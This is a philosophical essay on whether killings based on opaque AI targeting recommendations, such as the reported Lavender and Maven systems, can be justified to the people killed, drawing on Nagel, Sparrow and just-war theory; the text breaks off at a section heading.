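# Justifying a killing to its victims when the targeting recommendation is opaque

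## How a target is recommended, and what the objection says

A target recommendation is a computer system's proposal of a person, object or place as a target, for a human to approve or reject. Armed forces have used software in targeting for decades. Much of the newer software relies on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to large amounts of data until it sorts them well, rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Such a program can process more imagery and phone records than any staff of analysts. But its output is often opaque, meaning that the people who act on it cannot find out which considerations produced it, or why.

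One tradition in the ethics of war, best known in Thomas Nagel's 1972 version, holds that whoever kills in war must be able to justify the killing to the person killed. The reasons-giving requirement widens the audience to include the family, the commander who approves the strike and later investigators. Under this requirement, somebody must be able to state the justification for a killing to those entitled to hear it. The reasons-giving objection is that killings based on opaque recommendations fail this requirement. Judging the objection takes some knowledge of how a recommendation is produced and what a person who asks "why me?" is asking for.

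### From data to strike

Military staffs designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets in a repeating cycle, and software can help at each stage, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024). The Maven Smart System, a leading American targeting platform, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts with drone video. By 2019 American drones over the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video. The platform now also takes in satellite images, infrared readings and geolocation tags. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson puts its total number of feeds at more than 179 in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Software used to find particular people can also draw on phone records. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly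 took metadata from Pakistan's mobile network (who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said) and searched it for the routines of couriers working for terrorist organisations.

A model then turns the data into an estimate. The best-described example is Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used in Gaza, though most of what outsiders know about it comes from +972 Magazine's interviews with Israeli insiders. According to those interviews, the IDF trained the model on data about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the model then searched surveillance data on the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. Such a model measures only how closely a person's recorded data resemble those of known operatives, and a man's calls and journeys can resemble a fighter's for reasons unrelated to fighting.

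The estimate is a score of how likely a person or object is to be a target. Lavender's scores reportedly ran from 1 to 100, and the system drew on surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants. Skynet gave everyone it covered a score, high for suspected couriers and low for civilians.

Someone has to decide how high a score must be to put a person on the list. A lower threshold misses fewer of the people the army is looking for but lists more people it is not looking for, and a higher threshold does the reverse. Staff set one threshold for everyone, usually before any of them has looked at a particular man.

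The recommendation may reach the human as a name on a list or a mark on a map. In the Maven interface, yellow boxes outline possible targets such as ships or bases, and blue boxes outline places not to strike. The software can also propose means of attack. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed Maven turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow, comparing the available weapons and preparing a set of options for the commander. One system may also use another's output, so what looks like a single finding can rest on several models in sequence. Where's Daddy, an Israeli tracking tool, reportedly combined phone locations with target lists from other systems to show when a person had entered his home.

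The approver is the person who accepts or rejects the recommendation, and accounts of what approvers do differ sharply. +972's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. They also said that intelligence staff checked samples of the list only for the first two weeks of the war, and stopped when the samples seemed to show 90% accuracy. The IDF answered in June 2024 that Lavender only helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not verify either version and treat the reports as signs of a trend. An officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven only found possible targets and that humans double-checked them. But Manson's more recent reporting describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended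 up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, so it cannot show how common the habit is. The pressure behind it is clear, though, because by Manson's figures the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models to it, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

Three weeks into the 2026 American campaign against Iran, U.S. forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax, which cited the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on how the system had performed in the campaign, so outsiders cannot say how many of those targets began as recommendations.

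### Who orders the attack

All of the systems in this sequence are decision-support systems, meaning software that produces recommendations or analysis while a human orders the attack. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The distinction depends on how software is used, so the same model can be part of either. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which security services use an opaque object-recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human must decide what happens next, the human can look at the video, see that the person carries no weapon, and leave the person alone. If the same system is inside an autonomous weapon, the mistake may become an attack, perhaps out of range of anyone who could call it off.

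The example assumes that a person examines the recommendation. Nadibaidze and colleagues doubt that having a person in the loop guarantees much by itself, since that person may approve recommendations without scrutiny when the pace is high. This makes the reasons-giving objection more interesting when applied to decision support than to autonomous weapons, where nobody considers the particular victim at all. Someone using decision support does consider the victim, or at least has the opportunity, so it makes sense to ask what that person could tell the victim.

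### Three kinds of opacity

Müller's *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so a program may be clear to its programmer and opaque to its user. Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in 2016, and Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, applies them to targeting in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024).

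One cause of opacity is concealment. Somebody knows, or could find out, how the system reaches its outputs but keeps this from others to protect a commercial or military secret. Disclosure would remove this opacity, but Sullivan does not expect it, and he thinks armies rightly classify the workings of their targeting platforms.

Another source of opacity is the user's lack of expertise. The information is available, but the user cannot understand it. Training solves this, as does help from a trained colleague. Sullivan has the general public in mind, but an officer with no background in statistics is in much the same position.

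The remaining cause is the scale and workings of the model itself. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, of which there may be millions or billions. An engineer with complete access could print out every weight and every multiplication that led to a given score and still not know which fact about the man had mattered, because the steps do not correspond to facts that a person would recognise, such as "he met the commander on Tuesday". Sullivan calls this a mismatch between the model's way of working and human understanding, and he regards it as the hardest of the three causes. Disclosure and training would not remove it. A simpler model might, or a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output, but researchers disagree about how far to trust such explanations.

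Wood and Rebera add a distinction that cuts across these causes. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it given enough time but never has the time, for instance because the developers retrain it every few weeks, before any review can finish. It is opaque in principle when no human is in a position to understand it. They hold that virtually every system trained by machine learning on large datasets is opaque in both ways in core respects. Even if this strong claim about the systems' inner workings is true, people may still be able to learn something about what drove a particular output, for example by changing one input and seeing whether the score changes.

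Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know how a system reached its output. Under shallow opacity, the affected person does not know, but the institution using the system could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either, and under deep opacity they could not possibly know, whatever effort they made. His examples of outputs that can be opaque to the affected person range from a refused credit card to "target identified and engaged". The distinction matters for a killing because it affects what the victim can complain about. If only the victim does not know, the army may have a justification on file, and the complaint is that the army withholds it. If the army does not know either, it may have no justification to disclose.

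### Explanation, justification and excuse

Suppose a woman takes her neighbour's car without asking, and when she returns it he wants to know why. If she replies that she was late for work and saw the keys in the ignition, she gives a causal explanation, an account of what brought the act about, whether or not the act was right. If she replies that her son had stopped breathing and the ambulance was forty minutes away, she also explains what she did, but she offers this as a justification, a consideration that makes the act permissible. If she replies that she mistook the car for her own, because it was the same model and colour, was parked in her usual spot and opened with her key, she gives an excuse. She had no right to take the car and owes him an apology and the petrol she used, but he can hardly blame her as he would a thief.

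People often ask "why?" without saying whether they want a causal explanation or a justification. Müller argues that someone turned down by a computer system wants a justification in terms of reasons and would not be content with a causal explanation. He adds that the humans who based the decision on the software's output have to explain themselves, and that nobody needs to expect the software to explain its own reasoning. He does not ask for full transparency, but he does ask for more justification as the stakes rise, and the stakes of a killing are among the highest.

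The word "justify" is ambiguous here. Some philosophers of science define opacity by whether a person can survey the steps that justify a result, meaning the steps that give grounds for believing it. An officer may have excellent grounds for believing that a system is usually right. Those grounds bear on whether to trust a score, but they don't explain what makes it permissible to kill the man who has that score. In war, the usual explanation is that he is liable to attack, meaning that he has lost his right not to be attacked, through what he does or the role he holds.

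The answers available after a strike on a machine's recommendation can be sorted in the same way as the woman's. "The model ranked him above the threshold" is a causal explanation of how he came to be on the list. "The officer relied on a system that her army had tested and ordered her to use" may be an excuse. Neither includes a fact that makes him liable. According to *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), the real danger of such systems is that people confuse these answers. Confidence scores and procedural checks accumulate between the decision-maker and the killing until the violence feels technically authorised and nobody experiences it as their own act. The paper argues that any gap in accountability comes from institutional choices or negligence, not from the technology itself. Even if that is right, an institution that has taken full responsibility may still have nothing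 to say to the dead man about why it picked him.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. An army is fighting an armed group in a city. Its decision-support system uses phone records and movement data to give every adult in one district a score between 0 and 1, and the staff have set the threshold for flagging at 0.90. The system flags a man with a score of 0.92. The approving officer sees his name, his current location and the score. Neither she nor her staff know what raised the score, and the engineers who built the model could not tell her. It could be calls to a certain phone, a habit of switching his own phone off, a road he drives every Thursday, or a combination of hundreds of such things that nobody has a word for. She also has no independent grounds, meaning evidence about the man that comes from neither the model nor the same data. She approves the strike, and it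 kills him.

The target may have belonged to the armed group, or he may have been a plumber with customers in streets linked to it. The case does not specify which, because the reasons-giving objection is supposed to hold either way.

### The objection in five steps

1. A killing must be justifiable to the person killed.
2. Justifying it to him takes considerations about him that someone can state. It is not enough that such considerations exist.
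3. An opaque output supplies no considerations of that kind.
4. An approver without independent grounds supplies none either.
5. So a killing that rests on an opaque output, approved by someone without independent grounds, fails the requirement.

The objection differs from the complaint that nobody is to blame when software makes a mistake, because the officer may be fully to blame and still have nothing to tell the man. It also differs from the complaint that killing by machine is disrespectful in itself, because here a human ordered the strike. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, traces that disrespect to a breach of the "martial contract" between human combatants.

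The objection depends heavily on premise 2. Suppose that the man was a fighter and that his phone records, properly read, would prove it. Then there was a good reason to attack him when the bomb fell, and many people will think that this settles the matter. The objector has to explain why it does not, and one argument they could use concerns public authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that power is rightful only if the people subject to it can recognise it as rightful, and that to do so they need reasons they can understand and evaluate. Without such reasons, even accurate decisions look arbitrary. The parallel with the man's case is attractive but loose, because the argument concerns people who live under an authority and form beliefs about it. An enemy in wartime does not stand to the opposing army as a citizen stands to a government, and the dead cannot form beliefs.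 If premise 2 holds for killing in war, it must rest on something other than what people believe about those who hold power over them.

The strength of premise 3 depends on the kind of opacity. If an army merely conceals the basis of a recommendation, someone could still state considerations about the man to him, so the premise is false. The premise is most plausible when the opacity comes from the model's scale and workings and leaves everyone equally ignorant. Sullivan reaches a similar conclusion about the law in the Lieber Institute article. He urges states to make explainability a priority again, because commanders can hardly verify a target, as the law requires, if they do not know what information made it a target or how the system weighed that information. A critic of premise 3 will reply that the officer does have something to state, namely the 0.92. One of the main points in dispute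 is whether "people whose records look like yours are usually fighters" is a consideration about this man or only about a group to which someone has assigned him.

Premise 4 is well supported in the invented case and less so elsewhere. Raw phone and movement data mean little to an unaided human, so an officer who has only the model and its data has no reason of her own to give. People can interpret pictures themselves, however. In Wood and Rebera's example, the human may be watching the same video that the system analysed, and so may lack strictly independent grounds, but can still see and state that the person is unarmed. If the video had shown a rifle, the human could have stated that too. The premise therefore fits recommendations drawn from data that people cannot read for themselves better than it fits a system that draws a box around a tank in an image.

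The step to the conclusion also assumes that nobody else in the chain can state considerations about the targeted man. But an analyst might keep an ordinary intelligence file on him, with an informant's report and a photograph, and so be able to state them even though the approver cannot. The four premises do not settle whether that would be enough if the officer who approved the strike had never seen the file.

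## Justifying a killing to the person killed

Premise 1 of the objection holds that a killing must be justifiable to the person killed. Its best-known defence comes from *War and Massacre* (Nagel, 1972), an essay about the Vietnam War. Nagel wanted to explain why acts such as massacring villagers or torturing prisoners stay wrong even when they would bring large benefits. Utilitarianism judges an act by its results, so it permits any means if enough good follows. Nagel contrasts it with what he calls absolutism, which limits what one may do to another person regardless of the benefit. He then has to explain where such limits could come from.

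### Hostility and its proper object

Nagel starts from the idea that war is a relation between persons, so hostile treatment of someone must rest on "something about that person which makes the treatment appropriate". His first examples are ordinary quarrels. A passenger who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but he may not mock the driver's accent or flatten one of his tyres, because neither has anything to do with the fare. A candidate who is sure that his opponent would be a disaster in office may not blackmail the opponent over his wife's alcoholism, because that would attack whatever happened to be vulnerable and not what made the man worth opposing.

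The same holds in combat. Suppose a man is throwing hand grenades at your position. You may fire a machine gun at him, and Nagel thinks that, paradoxical as it sounds, you still treat him as a human being, because you are responding to the danger he presents. You could also stop him by shooting his wife and children, who are standing nearby, and capturing him while he is distracted. He might survive. But his family are no threat to you, and you would be using them to get at him. Nagel regards this as Hiroshima on a smaller scale.

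On this view, danger rather than guilt justifies an attack. In the rule against killing the innocent, "innocent" means "currently harmless". A hairdresser who supports his government's evil policies is therefore not a legitimate target, but a conscript driving a tank towards you is, even if he deeply regrets it. An army's justification to the people it kills does not have to include the claim that they deserved it.

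Nagel then tentatively suggests the test that the objection borrows. Someone rescuing people from a sinking ship can tell the person she leaves behind that she has to leave him to save the others. A surgeon can tell an unwilling child that if he could understand, he would see that the operation is meant to help him. A soldier can even say "It's either you or me" to the man he is bayoneting. But a torturer cannot tell a prisoner, as one person to another, that he has to pull out his fingernails to get the names of his friends. And no one could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

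A utilitarian would be willing to make both of those speeches if the benefits were large enough. Nagel anticipates this and replies that such a speech is really addressed to the world at large, with the victim as just one member of the audience who ought to see sense. He suggests that treating someone horribly puts you in a special relation to him, and that the defence of what you do may have to come from that relation, though he says this idea needs much more development. He also accepts that in extreme circumstances a person may have no choice but to do something terrible, although that does not make it all right. Nagel offers an alternative to the view that only outcomes matter, but he does not refute it. However, the laws of war forbid killing prisoners no matter how useful it would be, and his view explains that rule much more easily than utilitarianism does.

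### What the approver could say

The officer in the invented case approved a strike on a man because a model gave him a score of 0.92. If he was a fighter, the attack did respond to something about him. The officer also believed that he belonged to the armed group. Nagel allows that hostility may aim at characteristics that are "real or presumed", so the officer could tell the man, "You are one of the people trying to kill us." The soldier with the bayonet says the same sort of thing.

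But she could not tell him why she believed it. Nagel's examples don't address this problem, because in all of them the killer can see what the victim is, as when the victim is throwing grenades. His argument therefore supports a requirement about what makes a killing permissible, but leaves open what evidence the killer must be able to produce. The objector has to add that someone who may be wrong about the person she is addressing owes him her grounds as well as her conclusion, because the conclusion alone is just an accusation. Nagel does not make this claim, but it is plausible. If the man is a plumber, he will answer, "But I'm not one of them," and the question will then be what evidence she has.

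One passage in the essay seems closer to the opaque case. Nagel writes that when an attacker has no attitude towards the victim based on something about him, the violence becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". The attacker then operates on the victim without facing him. The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" fits this description uncomfortably well. But Nagel's complaint is about the approver's attitude, so it would also apply to a bored officer with a complete intelligence file, and it might not apply to a conscientious one who had only a score. Indifference and opacity are separate faults, and armies could fix either one without fixing the other.

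### Robots as killers and robots as tools

In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies Nagel's argument to autonomous weapons. On his reading of Nagel, an attacker must keep up an "interpersonal" relationship with the enemy even in war. She does so by recognising the features that make him a combatant. She also acknowledges his humanity by accepting that without those features he would have a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon picks the target, nobody does any of this. Sparrow writes that, in some fundamental sense, no one decides whether the target should live or die.

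Sparrow then concedes that his argument works only if the robot does the killing, and that a machine that is not a moral agent may be better described as a tool. If it is a tool, the relationship holds between the people who die and the commander who launched the weapon. She doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention, arguing that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared understandings, as it does with corpses. He cites an American opinion survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, and concludes that, by present standards, sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin".

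Sparrow admits that this makes the foundations of the case against autonomous weapons weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though he thinks they are strong enough to support a treaty banning the weapons. In a note he adds that the argument from disrespect will eventually lapse if the campaign for a ban fails and people get used to robots that kill, as they got used to artillery and submarines. An argument that depends on what people are used to is a shaky basis for saying what an army owes each person it kills.

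Neither version transfers easily to a target recommendation that a human approves. The stronger one depends on no human making the decision, and here a human does. If the software is a tool, the officer's relationship to the man is, if anything, closer than the missile officer's, since she has his name in front of her. As for convention, people's hostility to killer robots does not show that they would find it degrading to be killed by an officer who trusted a computer. They might, but it would take a survey to find out.

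Part of the worry remains. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, discuss the view of Deane Baker and others that autonomous weapons only carry out the intentions of the humans who use them. They call this view true but incomplete, partly because engineers train these systems rather than merely program them. The same applies to targeting recommendations. The officer intends to kill fighters, but she targets this particular man because he fits the model's pattern of calls and journeys, which no human chose as the mark of a fighter.

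Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a demand that applies more directly to approvers. Someone, he wrote, must take the time to apply his or her mind and "sign off" on the conclusion that force is really necessary in the particular case. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, quotes him while criticising the argument that machine killing violates human dignity. Haiden suspects that people like Heyns are really troubled by the machine's lack of consciousness. If so, the presence of a human approver would remove the problem. But Heyns's wording requires more than presence, and someone who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male has not applied her mind to whether force is necessary.

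Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, likewise questions treating a human's authorisation as the central safeguard, and Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that faster targeting may reduce authorisation to a procedure. An army could slow down, but an officer who spent a whole hour on the invented man would still have only his name, his location and the figure 0.92.

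### Permission between combatants

Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow may have missed the point of Nagel's argument. In their reading, Nagel cares about the person attacked, and an attack respects him when it responds to something he chose, such as becoming a combatant, rather than to his ethnicity or location. A machine that could distinguish combatants well enough could meet that condition. They therefore look for the wrong of killing by machine in soldiers' rights under the "martial contract" between combatants.

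Everyone has a right not to be killed. Soldiers who enlist can be thought of as giving up the part of that right that protects them from deliberate attack by enemy soldiers who follow the rules. In return, they gain a matching permission to attack. This arrangement comes with the role and needs no signed agreement. Only someone who can have duties can hold such a permission, and having duties requires understanding what a human life is worth, which on this view a machine cannot do. A commander also may not pass the permission on, just as an accountant may not send a client's financial papers to another firm when she has agreed only to let him see them.

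Skerker and colleagues consider a dilemma that a referee put to them. If the weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is only a means, and the human who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it seems to be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their rights to it as they do to each other. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons. They reply that a sophisticated machine might break the rules less often than people do, because it makes fewer factual errors and reacts faster, and still not understand why the rules matter.

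When a human approves the target, this theory favours the army. The approver can have duties, and the three philosophers insist that her capacity to act for moral reasons is what counts, whether or not she exercises it. Their example is a missile officer on a submarine, who never sees the people he kills but can still grapple with what he is doing. A soldier killed on an opaque recommendation would have no complaint of this kind against the approver, so long as she followed the norms of her profession. A critic could say that an officer who accepts every recommendation has outsourced the targeting, like the accountant. That may be right, but it is again an objection to rubber-stamping, and it would not apply to an officer who sometimes rejects a recommendation.

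The theory also applies less fully to the invented case than to conventional war. The contract covers service members, and irregular fighters who wear uniforms, carry their arms openly and obey the laws of war. Armies search phone records for fighters largely because those fighters do not wear uniforms. So even if the man belonged to the armed group, he may not have given up any rights under the contract, and his liability would have to come from what he was doing. If he was a plumber, he certainly kept his right against deliberate attack, because civilians under the contract accept only the risk of dying as an unintended and proportionate side effect.

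### Reasons that nobody will hear

The requirement to justify a killing to the person killed restricts the kinds of reason that can justify it. It is not a duty to notify anyone, so it still matters even though the man is dead and will never ask. In Nagel's example, the surgeon's justification is addressed to a child who cannot follow it, and it is a good one because it appeals to the child's needs. Similarly, an army that lays an ambush does not have to announce its reasons to the people walking into it.

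Critics of autonomous weapons sometimes reply differently, with examples showing that people can be wronged without knowing it. Sparrow observes that mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime although it causes him no suffering, and Haiden adds the case of a person who never finds out that their partner is unfaithful. These examples don't show that failing to have reasons is one way to wrong someone without their knowledge. After reviewing the main arguments, Haiden concludes that they do not establish that death by machine necessarily violates dignity.

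The appeal to the child is the better reply, but it invites an objection. Once the conversation is imaginary, a critic can say that the considerations only have to exist, whether or not anyone on the army's side could put them into words. That dispute is about premise 2, and premise 1 does not settle it.

### Strangers, trenches and uniforms

Gunners fire at grid references, and soldiers lay mines and ambush patrols, without knowing who they will kill. If soldiers could permissibly kill only people they knew something distinctive about, nearly all of modern war would be wrong. In a note, Nagel considers the possibility that modern war is too impersonal and large-scale to be an acceptable form of hostility between people, in which case his view would in practice imply pacifism. He doesn't pursue this, saying only that he is sceptical of the assumption that a technology dictates its own use.

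People who apply his argument to military software usually want a less sweeping conclusion, and they can reach one because a reason can be about a man without being unique to him. The grenade thrower is a stranger too. A gunner who shells a trench can say to each man in it, "You were one of the soldiers holding that trench," and this is about him even though it is equally about two hundred others. Sparrow similarly holds that a missile officer need not know who is at the coordinates but should be appropriately confident that they are legitimate targets. A mine's owner has no such confidence about whoever steps on it. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and Sparrow remarks that comparing new weapons with old ones may only make people more uneasy about the old ones.

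Armies have always killed people whose names and faces they didn't know, as the familiar reply points out, but that reply doesn't address the evidence for choosing a target. A bomber crew may have no idea why a certain building is on its list, but somebody on the staff does, or a scout who saw the ammunition trucks go in. An officer whose ambush relies on an informer can ask him how he knows that the patrol will come by that road. In the invented case there is no scout or informer, and the man was picked out only by a system that cannot explain its choice.

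The rule that soldiers may be attacked for their status alone raises a different difficulty. It lets an army bomb enemy soldiers while they sleep. This fits awkwardly with Nagel's idea that the innocent are the currently harmless, and the contract between combatants explains it better. If status is enough, the justification to the victim can be very short: "You were a soldier in the army we were fighting." An officer who approves a strike on an armed group can likewise say, "You were a member of the armed group," but this has to be true, and she needs some reason to think so. A uniform gives her that reason immediately. When the enemy wears none, his status is in doubt, so even if the rule lets armies attack members at any time, and she doesn't have to say what he did, she still has to say how she knows he is a member.

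### Killing people by name

Nagel returned to the subject in a 2016 London Review of Books review of Scott Shane's *Objective Troy*. The book is about Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and a leading member of al-Qaida's branch in Yemen. An American drone strike killed him in September 2011. Targeting individuals was not new, and the Brooklyn Rail (2016) points out that the Allies named and tracked Field Marshal Erwin Rommel in the Second World War. But Nagel was struck by how personal drones had made high-technology killing. A pilot thousands of miles away may watch one man for hours before firing, and President Obama spent hours each week on the operations and often decided cases himself.

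According to Shane, drone crews are often disturbingly aware of the humanity of the people they observe, and they suffer more psychologically than the crews of traditional bombers. Clancy Sigal, a reader who wrote to the paper, replied that former operators had described an institutional culture of indifference to the deaths of children. Both accounts rest on no more than some operators' testimony, but together they give reason not to assume that an attacker who sees his victim clearly will see him as a person.

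Nagel suspected that many people hate drone strikes because they are individualised. It is easier to be resigned to the slaughter of "faceless multitudes" by bombs and artillery, whereas a president putting a man on a list feels like an execution. Nagel calls this sense of more direct responsibility illusory, since he regards a drone strike as "just retail warfare" and the responsibility as equally great in both cases.

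An army therefore cannot defend opaque recommendations by saying they are no worse than shelling, because killing people anonymously has never made it less answerable for them. Nor can the objector claim that killing a man is worse because his name came up on a screen. Yet Awlaki's case shows how much an army can sometimes say about one person. American officials could have told him that he had arranged for Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab to be fitted with the explosive device that failed to go off over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. Abdulmutallab had told them so. Many people still thought the killing unlawful, because Awlaki was far from any war zone and the government had stretched the meaning of "imminent threat" to cover him. Whether or not they were right, they had an accusation to argue about. An opaque recommendation singles out a man as precisely as the president's list did, but the officer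 who approves it knows less about him than a gunner knows about the men in a trench.

### Three people to answer

After a strike, an army may have to answer to the target it meant to kill, a person it mistook for a target, and a bystander whose death it foresaw, and it owes each of them something different.

The army owes the intended target the fact that made him liable, such as his status as a soldier or his work making bombs. It owes him no apology, and Skerker and colleagues argue that a wounded volunteer cannot rationally resent an enemy who kept to the rules. His complaint about missing reasons is weaker than anyone else's, because he knows why he was a target. If the man in the invented case was a fighter, he could have told the officer more than she learned from the model. He can still rightly protest that she would have killed him even if he had been a plumber. That is a serious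 criticism of her, but a plumber killed in his place would have more reason to make it.

The plumber cannot receive a justification in the strict sense, because nothing made him liable to be killed. The army owes him an admission of that, and then whatever excuse it has. The value of an excuse depends on its detail. *Blips on the screen*, in the London Review of Books, describes an air force pilot who spent an afternoon over southern Afghanistan watching four tiny figures at the side of a road who looked like a Taliban party laying a bomb. He kept watching, and eventually a taller figure came out of a farmhouse and hurried the children in to supper. Had he fired, he could at least have told their parents what he saw, and they could have asked why he did not compare the figures' height with something nearby, or wait ten more minutes.

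The plumber's family cannot ask anything like that. Renic and Schwarz write that the target of an autonomous weapon cannot know how the system took his data apart and reassembled it into an "enemy object". In the invented strike, the officer doesn't know either. Nobody can tell whether the mistake was reasonable or whether the plumber's brother, who drives the same road on Thursdays, will be next.

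Sparrow holds armies to a very strict standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by saying that other soldiers typically kill three. This standard leaves room for honest mistakes, but telling an honest mistake from a negligent one requires looking at the information the soldier relied on. When a system's output is opaque, an investigator has little to examine beyond the decision to rely on the system. The officer also cannot know, when she approves the strike, whether the man is a fighter or a plumber. She needs a justification she could give him in either case, so premise 1 matters to the invented case even if he turns out to have been a fighter.

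A bystander's case is different because nobody claims that anything about the bystander warranted an attack. The London Review of Books' *Like a Mosquito* notes that some of the people killed in the American drone campaigns died because they were physically close to a wanted man. Catholic moral theology deals with such deaths through the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act that foreseeably kills innocent people if their deaths are a side effect and not the aim or the means, and if the harm is not too great. Nagel finds the doctrine useful but slippery. Suppose an attacker believes that twenty of the hundred people in a village are guerrillas. If he bombs the whole village, he can describe the other eighty deaths as side effects of bombing the area where the guerrillas were. Nagel answers that anyone who bombs the village slaughters the civilians in it, whereas a doctor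 who gives the only dose of a medicine to one of two patients does not kill the other.

The officer therefore cannot give the neighbour the justification used in the sinking ship case, because she is bombing his house, not leaving him behind to save others. She can tell him what the attack was for, how many deaths she expected and why no less harmful method would do. Skerker and colleagues think that civilians have reason to accept this kind of answer, since they want their own army to be able to defend them and no army can fight without some risk to civilians on the other side. But every part of the answer depends on the target having been a real one. If the officer cannot say why she took the man for a fighter, she cannot tell his neighbour what the neighbour died for, which leaves the neighbour worse off than the fighter, who at least knew why he was a target.

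### Who may stand in for the dead

None of these people can ask the question themselves, so others, most obviously their relatives, have to ask it for them. According to the London Review of Books review, Awlaki's father sued twice in the American courts, first when it leaked out that his son was on the kill list and again after the strike. Both times the government successfully argued that such military decisions were beyond the courts' jurisdiction. By 2013 survivors of drone strikes were also travelling to Washington, with the help of human rights groups, to describe attacks that had gone wrong.

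A relative can ask what the dead man would have asked and judge the answer, but cannot accept it on his behalf. A father may be satisfied to hear that his son died fighting, or no answer may ever satisfy him, but neither reaction shows whether the army's reason was good enough. Relatives also have a grievance of their own, and they may not know the facts. A fighter's mother may sincerely believe that he was a plumber. So someone who can examine the evidence, such as a court or an independent investigator, must also judge the army's reason.

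Before a strike, there is usually no relative to speak up for the target. Awlaki's father could do so only because of the leak. It is then left to the approver, or to a colleague or military lawyer assigned to the task, to argue that the man should live. With an ordinary intelligence file, that person can object that the photograph may show a cousin, or that the informant may owe the man money. If the recommendation is opaque, they can ask how often the system is wrong but cannot ask what it got wrong about this man.

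## Whether it is enough that a good reason exists

Premise 2 of the objection is that a good reason to attack someone does not justify the killing to him unless somebody can state that reason. One critic may reply that if the man in the invented case was a fighter, that fact alone justifies the killing. A more cautious critic may say that the army owes everyone in the district a targeting system that makes wrongful death less likely, and that supplying one meets the requirement. The objector has to answer both critics and also give a positive argument that reasons must be stated.

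### Being right by luck

Moral philosophers, following Derek Parfit, distinguish two senses in which an act can be permissible. An act is fact-relative permissible if it would be permissible for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is evidence-relative permissible if it is permissible given the agent's evidence, including how likely that evidence makes each outcome and how bad each would be. A pharmacist who hands over pills from a sealed bottle that the factory filled with the wrong drug acts permissibly relative to her evidence but not relative to the facts. A nephew who tries to poison his uncle's tea, but mistakenly adds medicine his uncle needs, acts permissibly relative to the facts but not relative to his evidence.

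Suppose a bored sentry fires at a figure moving on a distant hillside. He can't tell who it is, and most people who walk there are shepherds. The figure turns out to be an enemy machine-gunner on his way to a position above the sentry's platoon. Killing him was permissible relative to the facts but reckless relative to the sentry's evidence.

Someone who thinks the facts are enough will say that the gunner has no complaint. He had lost his right not to be attacked, so the sentry did not wrong him. Simpson and Müller (2015) agree in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that an attack on someone who is liable does not violate his rights, and that combatants have no complaint against being killed. The sentry may still deserve a court martial, but people can behave badly without wronging the person they act on, as the nephew did. And if a sniper with a clear view killed a second gunner in the same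 minute, it would be odd to say that the first gunner's family had a grievance and the second's did not.

This view also explains what was wrong with killing the plumber. Suppose the officer had excellent evidence against him, including an informant's report and a photograph, and all of it was mistaken. If permissibility depended on her evidence alone, she would have done nothing wrong and nobody would owe his family anything. But he had done nothing to lose his right to life, and his family would expect more than an assurance that the evidence had looked good. An objector who rejects the fact-relative standard gives up the best account of their grievance.

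The objector does better to accept that the sentry did not wrong the gunner but deny that this settles whether the sentry was allowed to shoot. The sentry had to decide before he knew who the figure was, and "shoot if he is an enemy" is useless advice to someone who cannot tell. The officer was in a similar position. She can only offer the man a justification she had when she approved the strike, and she did not know then that he was a member, because she had only a score that suggested it.

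Other people have a complaint against the sentry too. A drunk who drives home through a village without hitting anyone has still wronged the villagers by endangering them, and the sentry has likewise wronged every shepherd who uses the hillside. The officer's way of approving strikes endangers everyone in the district whose records might produce a high score. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, holds that the rules on using power should protect people from decisions that are right by accident as well as from wrong ones. He is writing about governments and companies that use AI on the public, but the point also applies here, because if the army was right about one man by luck, his neighbours have no reason to expect it to be right about them.

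However, the officer may be in a much better position than the sentry. If her system is usually right, it is not just luck when she kills a real fighter. Her defence then rests on the system's record, and the dispute is over whether she can use that record to justify herself to each person the system might flag.

### A system that lowers everyone's risk

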